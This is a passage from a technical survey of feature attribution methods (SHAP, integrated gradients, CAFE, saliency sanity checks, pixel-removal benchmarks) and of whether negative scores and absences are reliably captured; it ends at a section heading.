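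Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. The user sees the attributions but not the inside of the model, and applies some rule, such as answering "no" when the score is negative. The rule has one success rate when the correct answer is "yes" and another when it is "no". Someone who ignores the scores and answers "yes" 70 percent of the time has success rates of 0.7 and 0.3, which sum to 1. They prove that no rule based on the scores from a complete and linear method, including the rule based on the sign, can guarantee a sum above 1 over all models in the class.

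For a model with one feature, completeness makes the score equal to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Those two outputs do not determine the slope at the input. For example, −0.5x and x² − 2x both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and −0.75 at the input x = 1.5. Both functions therefore get an attribution of −0.75, but at x = 1.5 the first has a slope of −0.5 and the second has a slope of +1. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model can be a sum of one-feature functions, each of which can be replaced in this way without changing its attribution. If the model class contains both models in such a pair, any rule that infers the slope from the attributions must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

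The guarantee fails for the least favourable models, but the sign of a score can also mislead for ordinary functions. For x² − 2x with a baseline of 0, the score and the slope have opposite signs at every input between 1 and 2, which is half of the range in which the score is negative. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for polynomials of the form axⁿ − x, the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time. In their experiments on eight datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing. The tasks included finding spurious features, which a model uses but should not, and recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would improve the outcome for the person concerned.

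The plain gradient isn't complete, but it directly measures how small changes to a feature affect the output. Those changes may have to be smaller than any a user cares about. For example, the function f = −x + 0.001 × sin(10,000x) always stays within 0.001 of −x, but its slope at x = 0 is +9. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses tiny ripples like these to show that a gradient may give almost no information about a model's predictions even a short distance away.

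### Shapley values and logical relevance

A separate criticism is that a feature with a nonzero Shapley value may not matter to the prediction at all. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their actual values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any feature is dropped. Otherwise it is irrelevant, and nobody needs to fix it to keep the prediction or change it to get a different one.

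Their follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), gives an example with four features that are each 0 or 1. The classifier returns 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly one of the other three features is 0, and returns 0 otherwise. If all four features are 1, the output is 0. Fixing the first three at 1 is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that output, so x₄ is irrelevant. But x₄ has the largest Shapley value, +0.17, while the other three have −0.12 each. Switching x₄ to 0 leaves the output at 0, although the plus sign might suggest that x₄ counts against that output and that changing it would help to change the output. The score is positive because the classifier can only return 1 when x₄ is 1, so learning that x₄ is 1 raises the expected output as long as at least one of the other features is unknown.

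An irrelevant feature can also have a large negative score. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with three features that returns 1 whenever the first feature is 1. For one such input, the third feature has a Shapley value of −0.5, even though changing it, alone or together with the second feature, cannot affect the output. The −0.5 comes from inputs in which the first feature is 0, where the third feature's actual value always gives an output of 0 and its other values give 2.75 on average. The first feature guarantees the output on its own but scores exactly 0, because adding it raises the expected output in some feature orders and lowers it in others by the same amount on average. Létoffé and colleagues report similar failures in models whose output varies continuously, so the problem is not limited to models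 whose output jumps between classes.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such cases occur for any number of features above a very small minimum, but their lower bounds on the number of affected functions are loose. With five yes-or-no features there are about 4.3 billion possible functions, and the bound guarantees that at least 14 of them give some relevant feature a score of zero. The true number may be much higher, but the proof does not establish that the problem is frequent in the models people use. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected the *Refutation* paper in 2023. Huang and Marques-Silva disclose this in the paper and encourage readers to look at the public reviews.

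One objection is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), from the same line of work, replies that the early case for Shapley values promised more. It quotes a 2010 paper as saying that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. The quotation leaves open whether "no influence" means none on this input or none on any input. *The Explanation Game* (2019) proves the claim in the second sense: if a model never uses a feature, the feature's Shapley value is zero for every choice of reference input. That proof does not cover the irrelevant features in the examples above, because they affect the output for other inputs. Both sides are right under their own sense of "influence", but the critics' sense, influence on this input, is closer to what a refused loan applicant wants to know.

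Logical relevance has drawbacks too. It is all or nothing, so one very unusual combination of values is enough to make a set of features insufficient. A feature that matters in one case out of a million counts as relevant, just like one that matters in half of them. Relevance can also be very hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on assigning responsibility for the answers to database queries, acknowledges the doubts about SHAP and suggests other measures. But it notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Computing any score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features is hard for the same reason.

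The critics have since repaired the definition while keeping Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the failures to v(S), the function that assigns a value to each set of features S, and *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) identifies it as their only cause. The original v(S) was the model's average output. The new v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the four-feature example, the first three features then score ⅓ each and x₄ scores 0, as the logical definition requires.

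The repaired scores can never be negative, because adding a feature to a sufficient set cannot make it insufficient. They are an improvement for someone who wants to know which features the prediction depends on, but they remove negative evidence instead of correcting its sign, so they cannot show which features count against the prediction.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on eleven datasets, using a tool called nuSHAP to estimate the new ones. They measured how much the five highest-ranked features overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1, with extra weight on the top ranks. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits, although they conclude that there was essentially no correlation. Low overlap shows that the two scores measure different things in practice, but not which one a user should prefer.

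### When the sign can be trusted

These results show that bad cases exist, but a user needs to know whether a particular model is one of them. Linear models are not, and additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, are safe for some purposes. In an additive model, a feature's integrated gradients score and Shapley value, computed with a single baseline input, both equal that feature's function at its actual value minus the same function at the baseline. A negative score therefore means that setting the feature to its baseline will raise the output by exactly the size of the score, whatever happens to the other features. The score still doesn't show the effect of a small change in the feature, since x² − 2x could be one of the functions in the sum.

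Günther and colleagues study which kinds of models have informative explanations, meaning explanations that narrow down how the model might behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Its scores depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the one explained, and a deep enough tree can match any finite set of predictions on the remaining inputs without changing the scores. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows that the tree's depth is below some limit. Gradients become informative if there is a limit on how large they are and how fast they can change.

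If the slope is g and can change by at most β per unit, it must keep its sign within a distance of |g| / β. For x² − 2x, β is 2 and the slope at x = 1.5 is +1, so the slope stays positive within a distance of 0.5 and reaches zero at x = 1. But users rarely know β for a large network. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations may be tolerable for exploring data or debugging code, but they consider them a problem in legal and safety-critical settings, where people expect to rely on them.

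*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an essay by a practitioner, warns that perfectionism could lead to "explainability nihilism". In the writer's experience, different methods usually gave a coherent picture of a model. The essay acknowledges that this is anecdotal, and agreement between methods is weak evidence that a score's sign predicts the effect of removing the feature. For −2a − 2b + 3ab, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each feature a score of −0.5, yet removing either feature lowers the output.

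It is more reliable to remove the feature, as ablation does, and run the model again. Setting one feature to its baseline value takes one extra evaluation and gives an exact answer. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of defining the task first and then querying the model repeatedly, and they show that it can outperform more complex attribution methods.

The number of evaluations needed depends on the question. Removing every pair of features from an input with 100 features takes 4,950 evaluations, and with larger groups there are soon too many to check them all. For questions about a whole neighbourhood of inputs, the user can test a random sample. If a feature matters at 1 percent of nearby inputs, 300 random tests will miss it only about 5 percent of the time. The guarantee that Bilodeau and colleagues work out requires about 20,000 evaluations in one case, which takes little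 compute for a small credit model but a lot for a large language model. The same approach works for a model's internal components.

### Keeping positive and negative effects apart

Another response is to stop netting a feature's positive and negative effects against each other. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, start from a single unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack:

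y = max(0, 0.9x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ is 1 if the patient has chest pain, and x₂ is 1 if the pain gets worse with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. If both are 1, the sum is −0.1 and the output is 0. The slope is zero for both features at this input and along the path from the all-zeros baseline, so gradient times input and integrated gradients both assign 0 to each feature. A user would conclude that neither symptom mattered, but without x₂ the output would be 0.9. Shapley values do reflect the opposing effects, assigning +0.45 to x₁ and −0.45 to x₂.

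Dejl and colleagues define such a conflict by removal. One feature counteracts another if removing the first changes the output in one direction and then removing the second changes it back, at least partly. Removing x₂ raises the output from 0 to 0.9, and removing x₁ as well brings it back to 0. By this definition, a and b are also in conflict in the function a + b − 3ab, because removing a raises the output by 2 and then removing b lowers it by 1. Yet both have a Shapley value of −0.5, which suggests that they push the output in the same direction. Dejl and colleagues call a conflict hidden if the two features' scores have the same sign, or if a counteracted feature has a score of zero.

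The Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations (CAFE) method keeps two running totals for each unit in the network, one for positive influences and one for negative. The totals start from each feature's difference from its baseline. At each layer, a negative weight moves an influence from one total to the other.

Activation functions, such as the max(0, ·) above, are the difficult part because they can wipe out an influence completely. CAFE estimates the combined effect of the inputs, and also the effects that the positive and negative inputs would have had without each other. A setting c, from 0 to 1, determines how much weight these cancelled effects get. A backward pass then divides the totals among the features, giving each feature separate positive and negative scores. With c = 1, the combined score is +0.9 for chest pain and −0.9 for x₂. The −0.9 correctly matches the 0.9 rise in output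 that removing x₂ would cause. The +0.9 is what chest pain would have added without x₂, but removing chest pain from the actual input does not change the output.

In the small networks that Dejl and colleagues examined, an average of 49 percent of units had conflicts of this kind that gradient-based methods missed. CAFE with c = 1 was the most accurate method in every experiment on artificial data with known correct attributions.

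The tests on real data measured how far each method's scores were from predicting the output after large changes to the input. On standard networks, CAFE with c = 0.5 matched or beat every method of similar speed on all seven tabular datasets. On transformers trained on the same data, it did so on five. Most of the gains were small. On one credit dataset, CAFE's error for large changes was 30.2, compared with 36.3 for integrated gradients, but on criminal-justice data the errors were 29.9 and 30.2. Sampled Shapley values were more accurate on a forest-cover dataset but took more than ten times as long to compute.

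These tests used CAFE's combined scores, so they do not show that the separate positive and negative scores are accurate on real data. Dejl and colleagues prove that with c = 1 CAFE captures conflicts within individual units of a standard network, but they think it unrealistic to expect one score per feature to capture every conflict across a whole network. They also prove that CAFE satisfies versions of completeness and linearity, the two properties that the impossibility theorems assume, so its combined scores probably have the same worst cases as those of SHAP and integrated gradients.

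## Do negative scores reflect what the model has learned?

An attribution map can look convincing without depending on anything the model has learned. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, will outline the bird in a photograph without using a model. If an attribution method mostly does the same, its negative scores reflect the photograph rather than the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this problem, both of which destroy what the model has learned and check whether the map changes.

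### Scrambling the weights and the labels

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues computed a map for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers, and computed the map again for the same image. They worked down from the output layer, randomising more of the network at each step until no learned weights remained. If the map hardly changes, the method is useless for finding mistakes in what the model learned, because a model that has learned nothing would get nearly the same map.

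The second test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt". The network memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95 percent accuracy on the training images, but could only guess on new ones. The test compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. An explanation that is the same for both networks cannot depend on the real connection between images and classes.

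Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation hardly changed in the first test, even when every weight was random. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each unit on the way back through the network, so it discards negative evidence. Its maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the results depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores. They compared maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. When they took absolute values first, the correlation stayed high, and the bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Shuffling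 the labels also changed the signs but left the outline of the object visible.

This happens because both methods multiply a slope, which depends on the weights, by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which depends only on the image. For example, with a black baseline, a bright pixel might have a value of 0.9 and a dark one a value of 0.1. If their slopes are +2 and −1 in the trained network, they score +1.8 and −0.1. If scrambling the weights changes the slopes to −1.5 and +3, they score −1.35 and +0.3. Both signs flip, but the bright pixel's score is still larger in absolute value. A heatmap of absolute values therefore leaves out the sign, which is the part of the score most sensitive to the weights.

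*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan et al., 2021) confirmed that multiplying by the input puts the input's structure into the saliency map regardless of the model's weights. It also found that conclusions about images did not transfer directly to text.

### Black pixels and absolute values

In *A Note About* (2018), Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, objected to an earlier workshop version of these results. They repeated the weight test on 50 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and concluded that two choices in the analysis had made integrated gradients appear insensitive to the weights.

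One was to include the black pixels, which make up nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero in every network, trained or not. Zero is also the lowest possible absolute value, so in both maps the black pixels tie for last place and all the others rank above them. This agreement is enough to produce a very high correlation. If a share z of the pixels scores zero in both maps and the rest are in unrelated orders, the rank correlation is

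ρ = 3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

which is 0.98 for z = 0.8. Even with z = 0.5 it is 0.86, in line with a simulation in which Sundararajan and Taly found values above 0.8.

When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between absolute values dropped sharply as soon as they randomised the output layer, then settled at about 0.4. Some correlation remained because the trained and randomised networks' maps both still contained the brightness of the same image. To measure this effect alone, they multiplied each image by two unrelated random vectors and compared the results, which had an average correlation of 0.424. The two networks' maps were therefore about as similar as two random maps of the same digit.

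The other choice was to take absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to 0.0 even with the black pixels included. Black pixels then rank between the positive and negative scores, so agreement about which pixels are black no longer raises the correlation. In one example, parts of an "8" flipped from positive to negative as the network was progressively randomised. The trained network's map highlighted whole strokes, while the randomised networks' maps looked disjointed.

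The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues, published later that year, reports both signed and unsigned correlations, so the two sides now disagree mainly about how much the numbers matter. Adebayo and colleagues worry that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation. Sundararajan and Taly reply that the numbers contain information that is lost when the picture is made carelessly, though they agree that researchers need to study how people read such pictures.

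### What a changed sign proves

The fall in the signed correlation shows that the signs of integrated gradients depend on the learned weights, but not that they describe the effect of those weights correctly. Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, if someone reversed every sign in every integrated gradients map, the test result would be the same, because reversing two rankings leaves the correlation between them unchanged. Yet the reversed maps would show all support as opposition.

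Gradient times input is a less artificial example. Its signed correlations matched those of integrated gradients on the large ImageNet classifier that Adebayo and colleagues tested. But it can get the sign wrong, as it did for the curve 3x − 2x².

Pure noise passes too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, analysed a common measure of similarity between maps called SSIM, which compares them patch by patch. One of its factors is

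(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method assigns random scores, the covariance is zero on average and the similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given patch averages and no negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected similarity. The test therefore rewards noisy methods, and plain gradients in deep networks are known to be noisy.

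Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should stay partly the same when weights are randomised. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to a pixel, no random weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a good method will give that pixel a score near zero before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer and add it back afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so an explanation that changed completely would have been inaccurate.

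Strongly active units also tend to stay influential when the weights are random. If every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as every unit in another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3 percent chance of making the larger positive contribution to a unit in the next layer. This mainly preserves the size of the scores, because a random weight can still reverse the sign of a contribution. Binder and colleagues accordingly find the randomization test especially misleading when it uses absolute scores.

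They compared these results with a test that blurs the highest-scoring regions of an image and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Guided backpropagation did poorly in the weight test but clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients in the blurring test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes scores back through the network one layer at a time, did the same. Several members of the team helped to invent LRP, and the team acknowledges that blurring also has problems. They recommend using randomisation as a pass-or-fail test and not ranking the methods that pass.

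Even when a method fails, the task may be the cause. In MNIST the digit is the only object in the picture, so a trained network and a random one might both produce maps that highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph that came from a particular set of five classes. Guided backpropagation, which had failed on the standard tasks, passed on this one, highlighting just the espresso for a trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. The evidence is mainly example maps judged by eye, but it is enough to show that the earlier failure was not a fixed property of the method.

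### How similar are two maps?

Researchers still use the weight test, and the choice of similarity measure can determine the result. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because Binder and colleagues criticised it, but it compares the ranks of absolute scores, which cannot detect a change of sign. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a variant of LRP by randomising the last three layers of an image classifier. The rank correlation between the maps was about 1.00 and a measure based on the direction of edges was 0.99, but SSIM was about 0.45 to 0.56.

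A further problem is that maps without negative scores can have a high cosine similarity even when they are unrelated. For one such map, *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of image classifiers, found a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, where 1 means that the maps are proportional. But the rank correlation had become negative, and the overlap between the top tenths of the two maps was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine is high because all the scores are positive. Two unrelated maps whose scores have the same average, and a standard deviation of 20 percent of that average, have a cosine of 0.96. Unrelated signed maps that average zero would have a cosine of about 0.

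Researchers have run similar checks on internal features. They often find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few directions, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable pattern. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with learned weights and on ones with random weights. In many settings, the features from both received similar automatic interpretability ratings.

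*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Neither study tested the signs of attributions. But a negative score for an internal feature is only as informative as the feature itself, and an easily interpreted label does not show that the model learned to use that feature.

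### Removing pixels and retraining

Another way to test an attribution map is to remove the highest-scoring pixels and see how much accuracy the model loses. But an image with most of its pixels missing is unlike anything the model saw in training, so its accuracy may fall for that reason alone. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a procedure called remove and retrain (ROAR) to address this problem. The tester scores every image in the dataset, removes a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-scoring, and trains a new model on the altered images. Low accuracy is supposed to mean that the attribution method found the informative pixels. Many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random.

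Cai and colleagues attribute this partly to what they call the "sign issue". Removing pixels in order from highest score to lowest leaves the most negative ones in the image, and these can still carry a lot of information about the class. A pixel can have a negative score just because it supports another class more.

Removal can even make such pixels more informative. Suppose the same vertical stroke appears in 100 images of a "1", where its score is positive, and 100 images of a "7", where its score is negative. At first, the stroke alone does not distinguish the two digits. ROAR then deletes it from the 1s, because it scores highly there, and leaves it in the 7s. The stroke now appears only in 7s, so the new model can learn to identify a "7" by it. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that removal completely eliminates the shared feature from the rival class.

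They suggest keeping the highest-scoring pixels, removing the rest and retraining the model. High accuracy then indicates a good method. The table shows the percentage accuracy of retrained models when only a tenth of the pixels remained. ROAR corresponds to the rows where the lowest-scoring tenth was kept. CIFAR10 and STL10 are sets of small colour photographs, and SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the image.

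| Pixels left in the image | MNIST | CIFAR10 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 78.6 | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Plain gradient, lowest-scoring tenth | 88.9 | 74.1 | 62.2 |
| Plain gradient, highest-scoring tenth | 94.4 | 72.6 | 60.4 |
| SmoothGrad, lowest-scoring tenth | 89.3 | 84.2 | 65.9 |
| SmoothGrad, highest-scoring tenth | 97.3 | 83.5 | 62.7 |
| Integrated gradients, lowest-scoring tenth | 97.0 | 79.5 | 60.7 |
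| Integrated gradients, highest-scoring tenth | 99.0 | 83.9 | 72.0 |

With integrated gradients, models trained on the lowest-scoring tenth of the pixels reached 97.0 percent accuracy on MNIST, just two percentage points less than models trained on the highest-scoring tenth. By ROAR's standard, this makes integrated gradients the worst method on MNIST, well behind random removal. The accuracy also shows that pixels with low or negative scores can still be informative.

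The comparison is also a rough check on the signs. Cai and colleagues suggest that if a method assigns signs correctly, keeping its highest-scoring pixels should give better accuracy than keeping its lowest-scoring ones. Integrated gradients passes this test on all three datasets. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad pass it on MNIST but narrowly fail on both sets of photographs, although some of the gaps are close to the variation between training runs. Failing the test does not necessarily mean that the gradient is wrong, because its sign describes the effect of slightly changing a pixel, not of removing it.

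Cai and colleagues also tried ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores, so that removal takes out strong evidence of either sign. For this test they retrained only the classifier's last layer, which takes much less computation and keeps the rest of the original model. On MNIST, removing the 90 percent of pixels with the largest absolute integrated gradients scores reduced accuracy to 11.4 percent, close to chance, compared with 32.9 percent for random removal. Keeping the pixels with the highest signed scores gave 96.5 percent. On CIFAR10, however, removal by absolute value was no more damaging than random removal, with accuracies of 19.7 and 19.1 percent respectively.

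The case for the test that keeps pixels is partly circular. Cai and colleagues support the test by noting that it ranks integrated gradients first, as theory leads them to expect, but such a test should establish whether the theory holds in practice. Hooker and colleagues had earlier found the same test poor at telling methods apart. Cai and colleagues reply that this comparison mixed signed scores with squared ones, which are never negative and so avoid the sign issue.

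The results also depend on the model. With a tenth of the pixels kept and only the last layer retrained, ResNet50 reached 24.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet using pixels chosen by integrated gradients, compared with 13.0 percent using random pixels. For SwinT, the figures were 9.9 and 8.0 percent.

One possible cause is that opposing effects cancel out. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², with both features at 1 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients scores each feature 0, although setting just one of them to zero would raise the output to 1. A version of integrated gradients that adds noise along the path from the baseline raised SwinT's accuracy to 42.9 percent.

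Retraining has another weakness, whether the tester keeps or removes the highest-scoring inputs. The attribution map determines which pixels are missing, so a new model can learn to recognise the class from the pattern of gaps. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) showed this in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, using small artificial datasets built from logical rules, where they could work out how much the remaining inputs revealed about the answer. Retrained networks often did better than those inputs could explain. On the more complex datasets, even informed guesses about the hidden inputs could not account for the difference.

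### Minus signs in benchmarks

A benchmark that ranks inputs by importance also needs a rule for negative scores. Schwenke and Atzmueller compared three treatments: leaving scores unchanged, so that negative ones rank lowest; setting negative scores to zero; and taking absolute values. Their datasets combined AND, OR and XOR rules (XOR is true when exactly one input is true) and included some irrelevant inputs, which never affected the answer. A method failed on an example if any input needed for the answer scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant input.

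No treatment of negative scores was best for every method. Taking absolute values worked best for integrated gradients, while setting negative scores to zero worked best for DeepLIFT, although both methods explain differences from a baseline. KernelSHAP and SHAP-IQ are both based on Shapley values, but KernelSHAP did best with negative scores set to zero and SHAP-IQ with its scores unchanged. The choice makes no difference for Grad-CAM, which already sets negative values to zero in its final step.

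Even with the best treatment, integrated gradients failed on about a quarter of the examples and KernelSHAP on about 40 percent. Model mistakes do not explain these failures, because the small networks had learned their rules perfectly. Schwenke and Atzmueller explain only tentatively why the best treatment varies. Their criterion concerns whether an input matters, and a strongly negative score can indicate that it does. The success of absolute values for integrated gradients therefore does not mean that its minus signs are wrong.

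The same choice arises in benchmarks for language models. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method based on the change in a response's log-probability when a neutral token replaces the words being explained. Each word or piece of a word in the prompt gets a signed score, which is its share of that change. The paper presents positive scores as support for the response and negative scores as opposition.

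The evaluation of DeltaTrace mostly tests the positive scores. One measure checks whether the highest positive scores fall on the passages needed for the answer. Two others, RISE and MAS, measure how well the ranking predicts the effect of deleting tokens. Only RISE uses the signed ranking, in which negative tokens come last, while MAS uses only the positive contributions. DeltaTrace had the best RISE score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks with one language model. This is good evidence that it finds tokens that support the response, but weak evidence that tokens with negative scores oppose it. A more direct test would delete the negative tokens and check whether the response becomes more likely.

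*TRACE*, the study of questions about sound recordings, calculates what share of the positive scores falls on the sound in question, and does the same separately for the negative scores and the absolute values. This prevents opposing scores within one sound from cancelling out.

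## Can attribution show that something's absence mattered?

An attribution map scores only what is in the input. In the Irish setter example from Hesse and colleagues, it therefore cannot show that the absence of other breeds' snouts raised the class score. Attribution graphs, which map how a language model's internal features affect one another on a prompt, have a similar limitation because they leave out inactive features.

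A different baseline can partly solve the problem. If the baseline were a photograph with a spaniel's snout in one corner, the setter photograph could get positive scores in that corner for not showing a snout there. But the analyst would have to suspect beforehand that the snout mattered, and the scores would fall on whatever the corner does show, such as grass. Studying inputs that contain the concept is usually easier.

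### How a unit encodes an absence

Let C be 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and let x be the rest of the input. By Hesse and colleagues' definition, unit j encodes the concept's absence in the context x if its activity z satisfies

zⱼ(x, C = 1) < zⱼ(x, C = 0)

The inequality compares two versions of an input that differ only in the concept. It sets no minimum size for the drop, and it may hold in some contexts but not others. A concept here is any family of input patterns with a common effect on the unit, so people may not have a word for it.

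Such a unit has a negative weight from a detector of the concept and a positive input from elsewhere. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2a − 3b), where a is 1 if the picture shows a setter's coat and b is 1 if it shows a spaniel's snout. Its activity is 2 when the picture shows the coat without the snout, and 0 otherwise. The positive input can also come from an average over the previous layer or from a constant, in which case the unit is active whenever the snout is missing.

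Rightward motion excites some cells in fruit flies and leftward motion inhibits them, which helps the fly distinguish rightward motion from an approaching predator, whose image spreads in several directions at once. When Hesse and colleagues built a small network on this principle, integrated gradients highlighted the rightward motion but did not show that the absence of leftward motion also mattered.

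### The green-pixel model

They then trained a network to detect an absence. Each image had 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue or a mixture of the two, and half of the images also had one green pixel. The network had one output for "green pixel" and one for "no green pixel". Its first layer learned one channel that responded to red and blue and another that responded to green. The "no green pixel" output had a positive weight from the red-blue channel and a negative weight from the green one.

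A simplified version with made-up weights is

y = 0.1r − 2g

where r is the number of red or blue pixels and g is the number of green ones. For an image with r = 10 and g = 0, the output is 1. With a black baseline, each red or blue pixel scores +0.1 and the rest of the image scores 0. The map correctly divides up the output, but it suggests that the network recognises this class by its red and blue pixels, which are just as common in the other class. Integrated gradients gave the same kind of map for the real network.

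One method swaps patches between two images until the prediction changes. It identified the green pixel but could not show whether the network was using the pixel's presence as evidence for one class, its absence as evidence for the other, or both.

### Changing the input instead of the target

The first remedy that Hesse and colleagues propose, non-target attribution, calculates attributions for the target output as before, but on inputs from other classes. In the simplified model, adding a green pixel to the image lowers the "no green pixel" output from 1 to −1, so the green pixel's attribution is −2. A concept whose absence supports a class thus receives a negative attribution on inputs that contain it.

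On the trained network, this method also showed that red and blue pixels lowered the "green pixel" output, although they carry no information about the class. A network can therefore encode an absence that doesn't help with its task.

The second remedy reverses a common way of studying units. Researchers often look for the inputs that make a unit most active. For a unit that encodes an absence, those inputs will tend to leave the concept out, so Hesse and colleagues look for the inputs that make the unit least active:

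x̂ = argminₓ zⱼ(x)

They measure the activity before the activation function, because that function might turn all negative values into zero. They slide a window over the images in a dataset and keep the patches with the lowest activity.

This search can also reduce the computation needed for the first remedy. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and computing attributions for every class on every image is impractical. For each channel of an ImageNet classifier, Hesse and colleagues took the ten images with the least activating patches and computed attributions only on those. The average amount of negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for random images. Negative scores are thus common even on random images, partly because the method is noisy, and they warn that a negative non-target attribution does not by itself prove an encoded absence.

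### Pasting patches into photographs

A more direct test is to add the suspected concept and measure the unit again. Hesse and colleagues tested each channel in the last main layer of three ImageNet classifiers: two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, and a transformer, ViT-B/16. They took the 100 photographs that activated the channel most and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table shows average activity.

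| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, pasting a random patch into a photograph lowered the activity by 0.30, while pasting a least activating patch lowered it by 2.04, so the damage from pasting explains little of the drop. Compared with random patches, least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in the transformer.

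They also tried an older method by Mu and Andreas, which describes units by logical rules such as "A and not B". Pasting in the "not" concepts lowered the units' activity no more than pasting in a random patch did. A "not" in these rules means that the unit's active regions don't overlap with the concept, which can happen without the concept inhibiting the unit.

The test itself produces some of the drop in the table. Hesse and colleagues chose the patches for their low activity, and in the two convolutional networks they averaged each channel over the whole image. A patch with strongly negative activity lowers that average even if the channel responds to the rest of the photograph as before. The averaged channel still encodes an absence under the definition, but this does not show how much the effect matters for the prediction.

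One study identified the most important channel for each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, then pasted that channel's eight least activating patches around the photograph's border. The prediction changed for 84 percent of photographs, compared with 8 percent for random patches. But a patch showing another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When the study allowed only changes that raised no unit's activity, the prediction changed for 8.2 percent of photographs with the least activating patches and 3.5 percent with random patches. Inhibition alone therefore changed some predictions, but most of the 84 percent also depended on increased activity. The study tested only one channel per photograph, so it may underestimate the total effect of inhibition.

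The patches often came from related classes. For example, one channel important for recognising Border collies had low activity for patches of Leonbergers, which would make sense for telling similar breeds apart. However, Hesse and colleagues hand-picked three patches from each set of eight to make the pictures clearer, and the full sets showed that the channels encoded the absence of several concepts.

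### The skin-lesion experiment

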